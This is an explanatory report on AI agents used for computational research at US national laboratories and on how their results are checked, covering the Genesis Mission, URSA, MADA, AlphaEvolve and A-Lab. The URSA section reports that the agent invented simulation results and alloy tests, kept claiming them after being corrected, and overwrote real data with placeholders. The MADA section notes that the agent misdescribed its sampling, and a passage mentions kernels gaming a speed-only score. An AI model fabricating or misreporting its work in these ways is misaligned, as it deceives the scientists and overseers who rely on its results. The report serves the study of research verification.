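# Trustworthiness of AI agents in national laboratory science: what is required of autonomous computational research and how it is checked

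## What do AI agents do at the national laboratories, and what does it mean to trust them?

The US Department of Energy (DOE) sponsors seventeen national laboratories, whose work ranges from particle physics to nuclear weapons. These laboratories now use AI agents. An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to pursue a goal over many steps, calling tools such as code interpreters, simulation codes and the schedulers that queue jobs on a supercomputer. Given a research question, an agent can plan a study, write the code, launch the simulation and draft a conclusion. Before a laboratory uses that conclusion in a reactor design or a judgement about a warhead, it needs grounds for believing it.

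### The seventeen laboratories

Ten of the laboratories belong to DOE's Office of Science and three to its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the nuclear stockpile. DOE's *Office of Science Laboratories* page lists four more outside both groups, including Idaho National Laboratory, which works on nuclear energy. Contractors run all but one of the seventeen. For example, a company set up by the University of Chicago operates Argonne, and a partnership of the University of Tennessee and the Battelle institute operates Oak Ridge. Most are "federally funded research and development centers", which the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) describes as contractor-operated centres that do research to support a federal agency's mission. A laboratory therefore answers to a federal sponsor for what it reports,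 whether a person or an AI agent did the calculation.

The ten science laboratories study basic questions and build the machines for answering them. Fermilab works on particle physics, Princeton on fusion, and Jefferson Lab on the atomic nucleus. The ten also host large shared facilities that outside researchers can use, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Energy (DOE) Office of Science*. Together they had 28,445 staff and an operating budget of $9.8 billion in 2026, according to *2026 Futurist Awards Spotlight DOE's Genesis Mission* (2026). The three NNSA laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, exist because of nuclear weapons but also do plenty of ordinary science.

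Both groups depend on simulation, because many of the things they study are too slow, too costly or too dangerous to try out, or nobody has built them yet. Fusion devices and deep geothermal reservoirs are examples from the science side. On the weapons side the dependence is sharper. The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons underground in 1992, and without such tests high-fidelity simulation became a necessity for dealing with significant changes in the stockpile, as the National Academies' *Charting a Path in a Shifting Technical and Geopolitical Landscape* (2023) explains. The laboratories use it to design and maintain weapons, and to certify them. (The United States threatened in late 2025 to resume testing. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) shows UN officials still warning against it on 31 August 2026.)

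The three weapons laboratories share one simulation programme, and its newest large machine, El Capitan, can do 1.742 quintillion calculations a second. NNSA used to run about one advanced simulation a month. With El Capitan it can run hundreds a year, according to Service to America Medals' *Thuc Hoang and the Advanced Simulation and Computing Team*. That increase came from hardware, and AI agents could bring another by speeding up the work people do before and after each run.

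### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025 to use AI to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. Darío Gil, DOE's under secretary for science, directs it. According to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*, Gil told an audience in November 2026 that the country spends $1 trillion a year on research and development and that the mission should double what that money yields. Gil and the laboratory directors with him declined to tie success to any single result, so it is unclear how anyone would know whether productivity had doubled.

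The Genesis Mission began inside DOE and spread to more than 15 federal agencies, which had committed over $5 billion by July 2026, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). That month DOE chose its first 278 projects. National laboratories lead 87 of them, universities lead 168, and companies and nonprofit organisations lead the rest, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). The largest is a three-year, $60 million effort to deliver nuclear facilities faster and more safely. In October DOE added $159 million for twelve larger projects, along with six small ones, bringing the total to 297. DOE had also changed its wording by then, from "AI" in the July announcement to mostly "Super Intelligence" in the Department of Energy's *Energy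 Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

The project teams get access to a shared platform that offers commercial AI models, simulation agents, laboratory datasets and supercomputer time, with a single login for all partners. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) reports that DOE demonstrated it in July in a pre-recorded video, which disappointed some attendees.

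Much could depend on these systems in one of the mission's challenges. NNSA and the Department of War plan to pair "validated modeling and simulation with agentic workflows" to shorten the design, testing and certification of weapon components, including nuclear ones. The word "validated" describes the simulation, so the agent would need separate evidence that it can be trusted to decide what to simulate and how to interpret the output.

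A year in, the mission had about 70 organisations in its consortium and $2.5 billion in pledges from industry, largely in computing and access to models, but it was unfinished. Congress had not yet passed its budget for fiscal 2027, and both chambers had rejected a request for $1.2 billion for DOE's AI and quantum office. In FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, Gil said that getting the laboratories' data into a form that AI can use still required a huge effort, and that the upgrade of scientific instruments was "not yet done". Gil disputes reports that DOE is diverting money from other research to pay for Genesis, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026).

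### One study, step by step

A workflow is the sequence of steps that leads from a question to a claim. Suppose engineers ask how hot the metal casing of a reactor's fuel rods gets if a coolant pump drops to half speed. They choose a simulation code that solves the equations for heat and flowing water, or they write a new one. Then they prepare an input deck, the file that specifies the geometry, materials, physics and numerical settings, and submit the run to a supercomputer. The output is a mass of numbers, so someone writes an analysis script to extract the peak temperature and plot it against time. Finally, the engineers claim that the casing stays 80 degrees below its safety limit.

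Agents can now take on work at each of these steps. *Genesis Mission*, a set of Lawrence Livermore slides from July 2026, includes a diagram with separate agents for forming hypotheses, designing experiments, setting up simulations and analysing results, all connected to simulation codes and supercomputers. Several laboratories have built similar agents. Gil described the same chain in February 2026 and said it would have been science fiction five years earlier, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026).

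The claim differs from the others because an agent can draft the sentence about the 80 degrees but can't take responsibility for it. If the casing melts, the sponsor and the regulator will want an explanation from a person.

Mistakes can enter at any step in the chain, and the worst ones don't stop the run. A typing error in the input deck may crash the code, which is harmless. But a thermal conductivity in the wrong units may produce a smooth, plausible temperature curve that is 100 degrees too low. This is a silent error, a wrong result with no crash, warning or other visible sign. Human researchers make silent errors too, but an engineer who spends a week building the input deck has more time to notice an odd number than anyone has when an agent finishes the whole study overnight.

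How much this matters depends on how much the agent decides for itself. A group from Oak Ridge National Laboratory and partner institutions published a roadmap for the field in July 2026. In it, Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science*, use three levels of autonomy: tool, analyst and scientist. In the reactor study they would look roughly like this:

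- **Tool.** The engineer makes every decision and has the agent do well-defined jobs under direct supervision, such as converting a geometry file or writing the plotting script.
- **Analyst.** The engineer fixes the question, the code and the permitted range of pump speeds. Within those limits the agent sets up fifty runs, analyses them and reports back.
- **Scientist.** The agent decides what to ask. It might drop the pump and propose that a blocked channel is the greater danger, then design the study to find out.

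The levels apply to a system doing a particular job, so the same AI model can be a tool in one job and an analyst in another, depending on what permissions and instructions people give it. Most teams stay near the lowest level. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues cite a study of agents in production, mostly outside science, which found that most run only a handful of steps before a human steps in.

### Verification, validation and uncertainty

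Computational scientists checked simulations long before AI agents arrived, and they divide the work into three activities. The example of a cup of coffee shows how these differ.

A cup of coffee starts at 90 °C in a room at 20 °C. If it loses heat in proportion to the temperature gap, as Newton's law of cooling states, then dT/dt = −k(T − 20), where T is the coffee's temperature and k is a constant that depends on the cup. With k = 0.03 per minute, the exact solution is T = 20 + 70e^(−0.03t), which gives 58.4 °C after twenty minutes. A simple program would instead move forward in small time steps, calculating the rate of cooling at each step and subtracting the resulting drop in temperature. It gets 56.5 °C with five-minute steps and 57.5 °C with steps half as long. Halving the step roughly halves the error, from 1.9 to 0.9 degrees, as the mathematics of this method predicts.

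That is **verification**, which means showing that a code or workflow was built and run correctly. Here it means showing that the program solves its equation, which can be done without making any coffee.

**Validation** means showing, by comparison with measurements, that a result matches the physical world closely enough for its intended use. Suppose a thermometer in the real cup reads 52 °C after twenty minutes. The equation describes the cup badly, even though the program solves the equation well. One possible cause is evaporation, which the equation leaves out.

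A miss of six degrees could come from a flaw in the model or from an uncertain input. **Uncertainty quantification** means estimating how far a result could be wrong and from which sources. If k is known to within 10 per cent, the prediction runs from about 56 to 61 °C. The reading of 52 falls outside that range, so something is missing from the model. If k were uncertain by 30 per cent, the same reading would be at the very edge of the range and provide little evidence either way.

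An agent told to make the simulation agree with the measurement could raise k to 0.039 and report 52 °C. This close agreement would not validate the simulation, because the agent chose k to fit the thermometer reading. If the cup were then covered with a lid, evaporation would stop and the tuned program would be wrong again, with no warning. A second reading, taken from a cup with a lid and not used in the tuning, would expose the problem. That reading is an independent check, meaning a test that does not share the data, assumptions or model of the agent that produced the result.

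### Trust and trustworthiness

People use "trust" to mean both a user's willingness to act on an agent's output and how reliable the evidence shows the agent to be on a stated kind of task. The second is trustworthiness, and the two can differ. An engineer may trust an agent that has never been properly tested because its reports read well. Another may waste months redoing by hand everything that a thoroughly tested agent produces. Trust should rise and fall with trustworthiness, which researchers call trust calibration.

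Judging how much to trust these systems is especially hard. A junior colleague's shaky argument often sounds shaky, but AI models write fluently whether or not the content has support. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues point out that this makes unsupported output harder to detect. Enthusiasm is also a poor guide, since the audience at the July summit applauded the platform video before it played as well as after.

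### Faster than anyone can check

Ferreira da Silva and colleagues write, "We can now generate candidate discoveries faster than we can verify them." They think this gap limits autonomous science today more than any lack of ability in the models does.

As a hypothetical example, if an agent finishes forty studies a week and a specialist can properly check four, nearly 1,900 results will be unchecked after a year. The laboratory can leave them unused, but then the agent has sped up research very little. It can check each result less thoroughly and let more errors through, or it can find checks that run as fast as the agent does.

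How well that last option works depends on the field. In mathematics a computer can check a proof line by line, and the roadmap suggests this is why the strongest claims of autonomous discovery have so far come from mathematics and computation. A computer can only partly check a simulation. It can do much of the verification, like the step-halving test on the coffee program, and an agent could run such tests itself. But validation needs measurements, which take as long as the experiments that produce them. For nuclear weapons, full-scale measurements have been ruled out since 1992.

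As of July 2026, Ferreira da Silva and colleagues knew of no verified case in which an agent had made a new discovery and confirmed it by experiment entirely on its own. They propose matching an agent's autonomy to the cost, risk and reversibility of its actions, and raising it only as auditable evidence of reliability builds up. They also want high-consequence actions checked against measurements that the agent does not control. A stricter version would limit autonomy to what independent checks can cover.

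Either version would slow some work, but the Genesis Mission exists to speed work up. Gil has promised to act "with an urgency that will feel deeply uncomfortable", and LLNL quotes him near the start of its slides. The slides later advise people who build agents to start with bounded workflows and make each agent earn its autonomy.

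## What have the laboratories' own agents done, and what checked their work?

Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Oak Ridge have each described agents that do computational research, in enough detail to show what checked the results. Los Alamos and Livermore, the two weapons laboratories, have tried theirs mostly on designing fuel capsules for inertial confinement fusion. Lasers crush a small layered capsule containing deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, until the fuel ignites. Livermore first achieved ignition in December 2022. To get more energy, designers have to choose the material and thickness of every layer, and because laser shots are scarce, they compare designs in simulation first. The problem suits an agent because the simulation code gives every design a score.

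### URSA at Los Alamos

*URSA* (Grosskopf, DeBardeleben and colleagues, 2025) presents the Universal Research and Scientific Agent, an open-source set of agents that scientists can combine to suit a problem, with language models as the only reviewers. The planning agent splits a task into steps and sets out how to judge whether each has succeeded, and a second model returns the plan for revision until it finds no more problems. The research agent searches the web and summarises what it finds. The hypothesis agent runs a debate in which one model proposes a solution, another looks for flaws, and a third plays a competitor trying to defeat the proposal. The execution agent then writes code, runs it and fixes the bugs.

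No person has to approve any of these steps. Before the execution agent runs a command, another model judges whether the command is safe. Its instructions are to assume that Python and Julia programs are safe because the files come "from a trusted source". The execution agent writes those files itself, so this check offers little protection against the agent's own mistakes.

Grosskopf and colleagues tried URSA on tasks of increasing difficulty. The easiest was to find the lowest point of the six-hump camel function, a standard test with a known answer, and URSA wrote a working program in a few minutes. For a harder task, they gave it 484 results from Helios, a code that simulates radiation and fluid motion in a fusion capsule. URSA used them to build two surrogate models, which are fast learned approximations of a slow simulation. Each predicted a capsule's neutron yield, the usual measure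 of how much fusion took place, from five features of its geometry. URSA tested both surrogates on data it had held out, and both predicted well. The team had deliberately given URSA an inexact name for the yield column, and it found the right column.

The capsule task came closest to real research. The team gave URSA a published paper on a related type of capsule and asked for a five-layer design that would produce more than 10¹⁷ neutrons. The first design produced no yield. The team then told the execution agent ten times to run a design with a higher yield, and it got close to the best achievable yield in fewer than ten simulations. For comparison, the team used Bayesian optimisation, a standard method that fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next run. The best of four searches that began with ten designs needed 47 simulations to do as well. Another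 search began with 50 random designs and needed 18 more simulations after those.

That is a large saving, but it rests on three URSA runs and five ordinary searches. URSA also had a head start because it had read the paper, while the ordinary searches used no knowledge of fusion. This doesn't matter to a laboratory that just wants a good capsule, but it means the comparison gives little idea of how URSA would do on a problem with no literature.

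Helios, a trusted physics code that the agent didn't write, checked each design. However, this study used a one-dimensional version, which follows the capsule along a single radius and assumes it stays perfectly round. In real capsules, ripples grow at the boundaries between layers and can prevent ignition. Grosskopf and colleagues report no two- or three-dimensional simulation of the winning design and no experiment, so it's unclear whether the capsule would stay round enough to ignite.

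### When URSA made up its results

The failures in the paper's appendix are at least as useful as the successes for deciding whether to rely on URSA. During development, the software that connected URSA to Helios was faulty. On one occasion the execution agent noted that it couldn't use the code, but still wrote a summary of its results. The summary included a plausible optimisation curve and an invented best design, and someone who read nothing else would have had no reason to doubt it.

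Another time the team asked URSA for metal alloys with useful properties at very low temperatures. URSA planned to produce batches of up to 50 kilograms, weld samples and test them at 77 kelvin. It then reported that the tests had confirmed excellent properties, though it had no means of making or testing materials. The team told it so several times, with growing insistence, but it kept planning the tests and reporting them as done.

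The surrogate task also went wrong once, when the execution agent hit an error in its own program and, instead of fixing the program, overwrote the file of Helios results with placeholder numbers in the correct format. The team had a backup. If nobody had noticed, testing the surrogates on held-back data would not have revealed the problem, because that data would have been invented too.

The team's published instructions for the execution agent include the line "Do not generate any placeholder or synthetic data! Only real data!", which may be a response to these episodes. Grosskopf and colleagues give no failure rate. They recommend keeping URSA away from important data and logging its actions independently of the language model. Such logging matters for the Helios case because a physics code can check a design only if the agent actually runs it.

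Los Alamos has shown a similar system in public. In the talk *Government Agents*, Myshatyn (2025), the laboratory's enterprise AI architect, described a demonstration in which an agent set out to propose a capsule for Livermore. The agent read one paper, found and read related ones, came up with a design and ran generated code on the laboratory's supercomputers. Myshatyn described no approval step. The demonstration ended with a simulated slice through a capsule and a design that the agent predicted would maximise yield. This shows that an agent can link these steps, but not how good the capsule is, because there was no yield figure or rival design to compare it with.

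In April 2026, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Meet URSA* (2026) listed features still to be developed, including better safeguards against hallucination and ways for experts to correct URSA as it works. By October, scientists at the laboratory were using URSA to explore ranges of designs, run sets of simulations and build surrogate models, according to DeBardeleben's *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026). URSA can also hold "symposia", in which several agents work on the same problem. DeBardeleben, one of URSA's developers, warns that agreement among models that share training data and ways of failing can't establish that an idea is sound. The warning also applies to the reviewers inside URSA, since all the models in the 2025 tests came from OpenAI.

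### MADA at Lawrence Livermore

R&D World reports a demonstration of Livermore's Multi-Agent Design Assistant (MADA) in which a designer supplied a hand-drawn capsule and a request in ordinary English. A language model that the team had fine-tuned on the documentation for MARBL, Livermore's multiphysics code, turned these into a complete input deck and ran thousands of variations. Individual studies have included tens of thousands of simulations on Tuolumne, a smaller supercomputer related to El Capitan. Jon Belof, who leads the project, expects researchers to move from running ensembles of simulations to running "ensembles of ideas".

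Converting the drawing is a risky step to automate, because a misread thickness would put the same undetected error in every run of the study. R&D World doesn't describe how anyone checked the deck against the drawing. *Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Design Exploration on High Performance Computing Systems* (Menon, Jekel and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of the agent that builds the mesh, the grid of cells on which a code solves its equations. For one of the agent's two meshing tools, the test compares the agent's commands with a script that a person wrote, and the bounding box of the agent's shape with that of the person's version. The bounding-box comparison can miss errors, because different shapes can have the same bounding box.

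MADA's agents have less freedom than URSA's. They mostly choose from a fixed set of tools, such as one that submits a batch of jobs and one that calculates a score, rather than write their own code. If an agent enters an invalid value, the software around the tool rejects it and returns an error so the agent can try again. Menon and colleagues found that agents made fewer mistakes with narrow tools like these than with broad ones.

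Shachar, Fernández-Godino and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Design Assistant for the Simulation of Inertial Fusion Energy*, used MADA to look for capsules that would ignite. MADA could vary the thickness of five capsule layers. In the published prompt, the user tells the agent to propose 20 designs, wait for confirmation and then evaluate exactly one batch. A design passed if its fuel became hot and dense enough to cross a standard theoretical threshold for ignition. One of the first 20 designs passed, then 15 of the next 20, and then all of those in the final round.

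Professor, a surrogate model that the team had trained on about 3,000 MARBL simulations, scored these designs in place of MARBL itself. The agent looked at plots from Professor to decide what to try next. A search like this tends to favour designs that the surrogate overrates, so the winning design most needs a full MARBL simulation, but Shachar and colleagues don't report running one.

Two smaller errors also got through. The agent said it had chosen its first 20 designs by Latin hypercube sampling, a method that divides each variable's range into 20 equal intervals and takes one value from each. The designs in the appendix don't fit that description. For example, two of the gas radii, 210 and 216 micrometres, fall in the same interval. In the first ten designs, all five thicknesses also rise together, so half the batch lies along a single line through the design space. The search succeeded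 anyway, but a reader who trusted the agent's account would overestimate how widely it had explored.

The other error concerns the design the agent named as best, which had an areal density (a measure of how much fuel lies between the centre and the edge) of 0.21 grams per square centimetre. The same five thicknesses appear again in the final round with a value of 0.18. The other designs in that round range from 0.17 to 0.20, so the difference is large enough to change which design ranks first. Perhaps the agent misread a plot. Running the same design twice and comparing the numbers would have caught this without any knowledge of physics.

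### MADA's later studies

The 2026 paper by Menon and colleagues returns to full simulations. Its first study looked at ripples on the boundary between two materials, which a one-dimensional code can't show. When a shock wave crosses the boundary, the ripples can grow into jets, and the team asked MADA for starting conditions that would suppress this growth. MADA ran 20 designs in Laghos, an open-source fluid code, and then another 20 near the best of those. The score improved by about 10 per cent, from 4.1 to 3.7. The study took about 40 minutes, and Menon and colleagues estimate that an expert would typically need days. They don't compare MADA's choices with 40 random designs, so the evidence is better for the time saved than for the quality of the search.

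Their second study again used a surrogate, for a copper plate hitting a copper target with a rippled surface. The surrogate takes about 10 milliseconds per design, compared with 30 minutes for MARBL. They compared five MADA runs with 100 runs of a conventional optimiser that follows the slope of the score from a random start. When the goal was the smallest jet, all five MADA runs found the best answer in fewer than 40 tries, while many of the conventional runs got stuck. But that task is fairly easy with some knowledge of physics, because a flat surface has no ripples to grow.

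MADA did worse when the goal was the largest jet. Its runs settled on a score of 277, which the agent wrote "might already be close to the global maximum". Comparison with the conventional optimiser showed that it was only a local maximum. The agent's own reasoning would not have revealed this, although Menon and colleagues count that reasoning among MADA's advantages and found that it made experts more confident. They did use full simulations to confirm the general region found with the surrogate, and they recommend doing so routinely.

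The third study was the largest, with 1,800 MARBL runs. It dealt with a heavy fluid accelerating into a lighter one, which makes the two mix. MADA could vary ten quantities to keep them apart, and it scored each run with

Q = (1/A) ∫ 4α(1 − α) dA,

where α is the share of heavy fluid at each point and A is the total area. Q is 0 if the fluids stay separate and 1 if they mix evenly everywhere.

MADA began with 200 runs spread across all ten variables. The two best runs had different settings for the shape of the initial ripple. MADA proposed refining each of them and running two smaller studies that swapped their ripple shapes. One of these smaller studies, with only 60 runs, produced the best design of the campaign, with Q = 0.0179. The best of the first 200 runs scored 0.0244, and a follow-up with 1,000 runs got no lower than 0.0202.

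A person approved each follow-up before MADA launched it. In early trials, fully autonomous agents had wasted computer time on badly conceived runs. Menon and colleagues concluded that "bounded autonomy is more useful than full autonomy", with agents doing the routine work and experts deciding on the steps that need the most computing. Limiting autonomy is as much about saving computer time as about trust, since a bad batch of 1,000 runs is a waste even if nobody believes the results.

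MARBL is a production code, so each Q value comes from solid software. But the team doesn't report repeating the winning run on a finer mesh, the equivalent of halving the time step in the coffee example. A run could also score well for a dull reason. The variables appear to include gravity and the densities of the two fluids, and weaker gravity would reduce mixing, but researchers would learn little about capsules from that. Only someone who knows the purpose of the study can judge whether the winning run is interesting.

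### AlphaEvolve on Frontier

Oak Ridge has used AlphaEvolve, an agent from Google DeepMind, to make simulation codes faster. AlphaEvolve starts with an existing program and a way of scoring it. It generates new versions, scores each one and uses the scores to guide the next round (Google Cloud, *AlphaEvolve for HPC use cases*). Google DeepMind announced its support for the Genesis Mission in December 2025 (Kohli and Lue, 2025, *Google DeepMind supports U.S. Department of Energy on Genesis*). Oak Ridge researchers then connected AlphaEvolve to Frontier, the laboratory's largest supercomputer, through an early-access programme. According to InfoQ (2026), it writes GPU kernels there, which are short routines that run on graphics processors and do much of the heavy arithmetic in a simulation.

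Oscar Hernandez, a senior computer scientist at Oak Ridge, told MeriTalk that some optimisation work that could take months or even years now took "something like days". The interview includes no figures for how much faster the codes became.

The results depended heavily on the scoring. If the score counts only speed, a program can score highly by skipping the work and immediately returning zero. Hernandez's team used scores that emphasised correctness. They also encouraged mixed precision, doing some of the arithmetic with fewer digits to save time.

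These two aims conflict, because arithmetic with fewer digits gives a slightly different answer. The score can't require identical output, so someone has to decide how much difference is acceptable. For example, a kernel might earn points for speed only if its output stays within one part in a million of the original. That limit would be a scientific judgement, and one that suits a weather forecast could be wrong for a reactor. Once people have set the limit, a computer can apply it to thousands of candidates.

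After code passes the tests, Oak Ridge researchers test it further and rigorously, and have experts review it, before it goes into a scientific application. A kernel could match the original on every test input and still fail on one that nobody tried. Other users of AlphaEvolve have the same difficulty. In the work on encryption software described in *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a programmer reviews the best version before merging it. Automatically checking that old and new code are equivalent is still an unsolved research problem, according to the paper.

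That leaves the last check to people. As the volume of AI output grows, Hernandez said, "we're starting to become the bottleneck in verifying it".

Oak Ridge is also applying agents to problems whose solutions are harder to score. TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* reports that FADO, an agentic workflow for designing fusion pilot plants, has time on the laboratory's new AI machine. FADO is meant to combine simulation with robotics and maintenance planning. A test suite can compare two kernels, but a plant's ease of maintenance will probably remain a matter of opinion until one is built.

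### What the codes and tests could catch

When they worked as intended, all of these systems used something other than a language model to score candidates. URSA used Helios; MADA used Laghos, MARBL or a surrogate trained on MARBL; and AlphaEvolve used tests of speed and correctness. This protects against bad proposals, because an agent's arguments for a capsule don't change the yield that Helios calculates.

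Checking a surrogate against the simulation code it was trained on gives much less protection against errors in the code itself. When MADA selects a capsule because a MARBL surrogate predicts ignition, a MARBL run can show whether the surrogate reproduced MARBL's result, but not whether that result is right, since the surrogate was trained on MARBL simulations. An independent check would require a different code or, better, a measurement.

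The codes also did not check what the agents wrote about their work. URSA's invented optimisation curve, MADA's description of its sampling and its guess about the maximum were all errors in the text around the simulations. People found the URSA failures by looking at what the agent had done. Some of this checking doesn't need an expert, since a short program could confirm that Helios ran or that each interval contains one value. But in these studies, only expert judgement covered choosing the score, deciding whether 1,000 more runs were worthwhile, and deciding whether the simulation included the physics that matters.

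None of these agents measured anything, unlike Lawrence Berkeley's A-Lab, where robots make and test new materials. Shachar and colleagues write that before MADA could design experiments for a real laser facility, it would need, among other things, calibration to experimental data, uncertainty quantification, an allowance for known gaps between the model and reality, and validation against measurements. None of the capsule studies met these requirements.

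## What happened when an autonomous laboratory's discoveries were checked?

A-Lab, the robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, mixes powdered ingredients, heats them and measures what comes out. In November 2023 its team reported in *Nature* that it had made 41 novel compounds in 17 days. Outside chemists examined the data and concluded that none of the compounds was new. *Nature* published a correction in 2026 that kept most of the syntheses but no longer presented the materials as new.

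### From a database to a powder

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) took its targets from the Materials Project, a public database of crystals with calculated properties. Each target had to be marked "theoretical", meaning that the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the standard catalogue of known structures, had no matching record. Each also had to be calculated to be stable, or very nearly so. A compound is stable if no mixture of other compounds of the same elements has a lower energy. The team excluded toxic, radioactive and very rare elements, anything that reacts with air, and compositions found in a large collection of published syntheses, then chose 58 targets with readily available ingredients.

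A-Lab ran on several specialised models, not one large language model. To choose a recipe, one model searched 33,343 published procedures for the known material most similar to the target and adapted its ingredients. For a magnesium nickel phosphate, it started from a barium magnesium phosphate and replaced the barium ingredient with nickel oxide. A second model chose the temperature. If these recipes failed to produce a powder in which the target made up more than half, another algorithm used the reactions observed so far to suggest a different route. Robot arms mixed the powders, moved them in and out of the furnaces, ground the products and put them in an X-ray machine. A-Lab tried 355 recipes, and the team counted 41 of the 58 targets as made, a success rate of 71 per cent.

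### How a good fit can be wrong

A crystal scatters X-rays strongly at certain angles, which gives a pattern of peaks. The angles depend on the spacing of the atoms, and the heights depend largely on which atoms sit where. In Rietveld refinement, an analyst proposes a structure, calculates the pattern it should give, and adjusts quantities such as the size of the repeating unit until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. A common measure of the mismatch is

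R = √[ Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − cᵢ)² / Σ wᵢyᵢ² ],

where yᵢ is the measured intensity at angle i, cᵢ is the calculated intensity, and wᵢ is a weight that reflects how precise the measurement is.

R can be low even when the model has a serious fault. Suppose a pattern has one peak of height 100 and all the weights are equal. A model that makes this peak 95 high has an R of 5 per cent. So does a model that gets the peak right but also predicts a second peak, of height 5, that isn't there. The first mismatch may be a detail of peak shape, while the second may mean that the whole structure is wrong. A fit also tests only the structures someone thought to try. And a complicated structure has so many adjustable quantities that it can fit a pattern without being correct.

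Ordered and disordered versions of a crystal are easy to confuse in this way. Suppose magnesium and nickel atoms share one set of positions. In an ordered version, the two metals alternate in a repeating arrangement, like the colours of a chessboard, while in a disordered version they fill the positions at random. The positions are the same, so most of the peaks are too. Ordering often adds a few peaks or changes some heights, but if the two elements have nearly the same number of electrons, the difference can be too small to see. Real crystals are often disordered, but the Materials Project contains only ordered versions because the calculations behind it need a whole atom in each position.

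In the first of A-Lab's two automated analysis steps, a neural network compared the measured pattern with simulated patterns for the target and for known compounds of the same elements. It ran 100 times, each time with half its connections switched off at random, and its confidence was the share of runs that agreed. All 100 runs relied on the same training, so their agreement was no more independent than that of URSA's internal reviewers.

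A second program then did the Rietveld refinement. In the supplement to their paper, Szymanski and colleagues say they trained this program on eight patterns from samples of a single compound, rewarding it for lowering R. They tested it on three mixtures of two known compounds, and it estimated the proportions well. These tests didn't check whether it could tell an ordered crystal from a disordered one.

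### The critics' count

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined the 41 compounds from the autonomous run and two more that the A-Lab team had made by regrinding or reheating samples. A-Lab had classified 36 of the 43 as full successes and seven as partial successes, in which the target made up less than half of the powder. Leeman, Liu and colleagues found four kinds of error among the 36.

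| Error | Compounds affected (of 36) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The fit is very poor, often missing strong peaks | 18 | Ba₂ZrSnO₆, where two known compounds and leftover ingredients fit much better |
| The team fitted a different structure from the predicted one | 8 | Mg₃NiO₄, predicted as ordered but fitted as disordered |
| There is no evidence of the predicted ordering, and a disordered version is already known | 24 | Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃, a relative of an ancient pigment |
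| The compound is correct but already reported | 3 | MnAgO₂ |

Many compounds had more than one error, and only one of the 36 had none. Leeman and colleagues accepted that three compounds, or 5 per cent of the 58 targets, had been made as predicted. All three were in the literature by the time *Nature* published the paper.

For Mg₃NiO₄, the ordered structure should give a peak near 21.1 degrees, but the measured pattern has no such peak. Chemists have long known that magnesium oxide and nickel oxide mix in any proportion, and that the repeating unit shrinks steadily as nickel replaces magnesium. Its edge is 4.214 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) in pure magnesium oxide and 4.172 in pure nickel oxide. In A-Lab's sample it was 4.203. Since (4.214 − 4.203)/(4.214 − 4.172) is about 0.26, roughly a quarter of the metal atoms are nickel, as the recipe intended, but they are mixed with the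 magnesium in the disordered arrangement chemists already knew.

The ordered and disordered versions of Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃ are harder to tell apart. Tin and antimony are neighbours in the periodic table, and X-rays barely distinguish them, so the two versions give almost identical patterns. Chemists described the disordered version in the 1980s. For another compound, MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, ordering would add a peak at 9.3 degrees, but A-Lab's scans started at 10 degrees.

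The evidence against A-Lab is stronger for some compounds than for others. Leeman and colleagues worked from patterns they had reconstructed from published plots, and they don't claim their fits are definitive. The missing peak is good evidence against an ordered Mg₃NiO₄, but the X-ray data can't establish whether the ordered version of the tin compound formed. The critics argue that if a known material explains the data, there is no reason to conclude that a new one formed. This is a sensible rule for judging a claimed discovery, but it doesn't prove that the ordered version was absent.

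### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, who heads the Berkeley group, first replied in December 2023. According to Chemistry World, he posted additional data on LinkedIn in response to an early analysis that Robert Palgrave, one of the critics, had posted on X. VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* says these data supported the claim that the compounds had the right ingredients. It also quotes Ceder as conceding, about the X-ray diffraction (XRD) analysis, that "a human can perform a higher-quality [XRD] refinement on these samples". But having the right ingredients doesn't answer the main objection, because the ordered and disordered versions have the same ones.

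The formal correction came more than two years after the paper. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, in *Author Correction*, report that they reanalysed the patterns by hand and that reviewers assessed the new analysis. This time the team checked whether known compounds could explain the peaks, which is the test the critics had asked for. The reanalysis confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes. The other four were inconclusive, because X-rays alone couldn't separate the target from known compounds. (These 36 are not the same set as the critics' 36.)

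The team removed the forty-first compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because it had mistakenly been included in the training data. The study was meant to show that A-Lab could find recipes for unfamiliar targets, and a model may succeed on a familiar one by reproducing its training data. With these changes, the result fell from 41 of 58 targets to 36 of 57, or 63 per cent.

The correction also says that "novel" meant "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science", and that the original wording could be misinterpreted. This explanation is only partly convincing, because although the 2023 text defined the targets as new to the lab, it also stated that, to the best of the team's knowledge, 52 of the 58 had no previous synthesis reports. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues describe the correction more bluntly, as a retraction of the novelty claims.

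The correction replaced "novel materials" with "inorganic materials" in the title and removed the sentence about the 52 targets. A table in the corrected supplement lists earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for 44 of the 57 targets, though the report on CaFe₂P₂O₉, which mineralogists found in nature, appeared after the team had submitted its paper.

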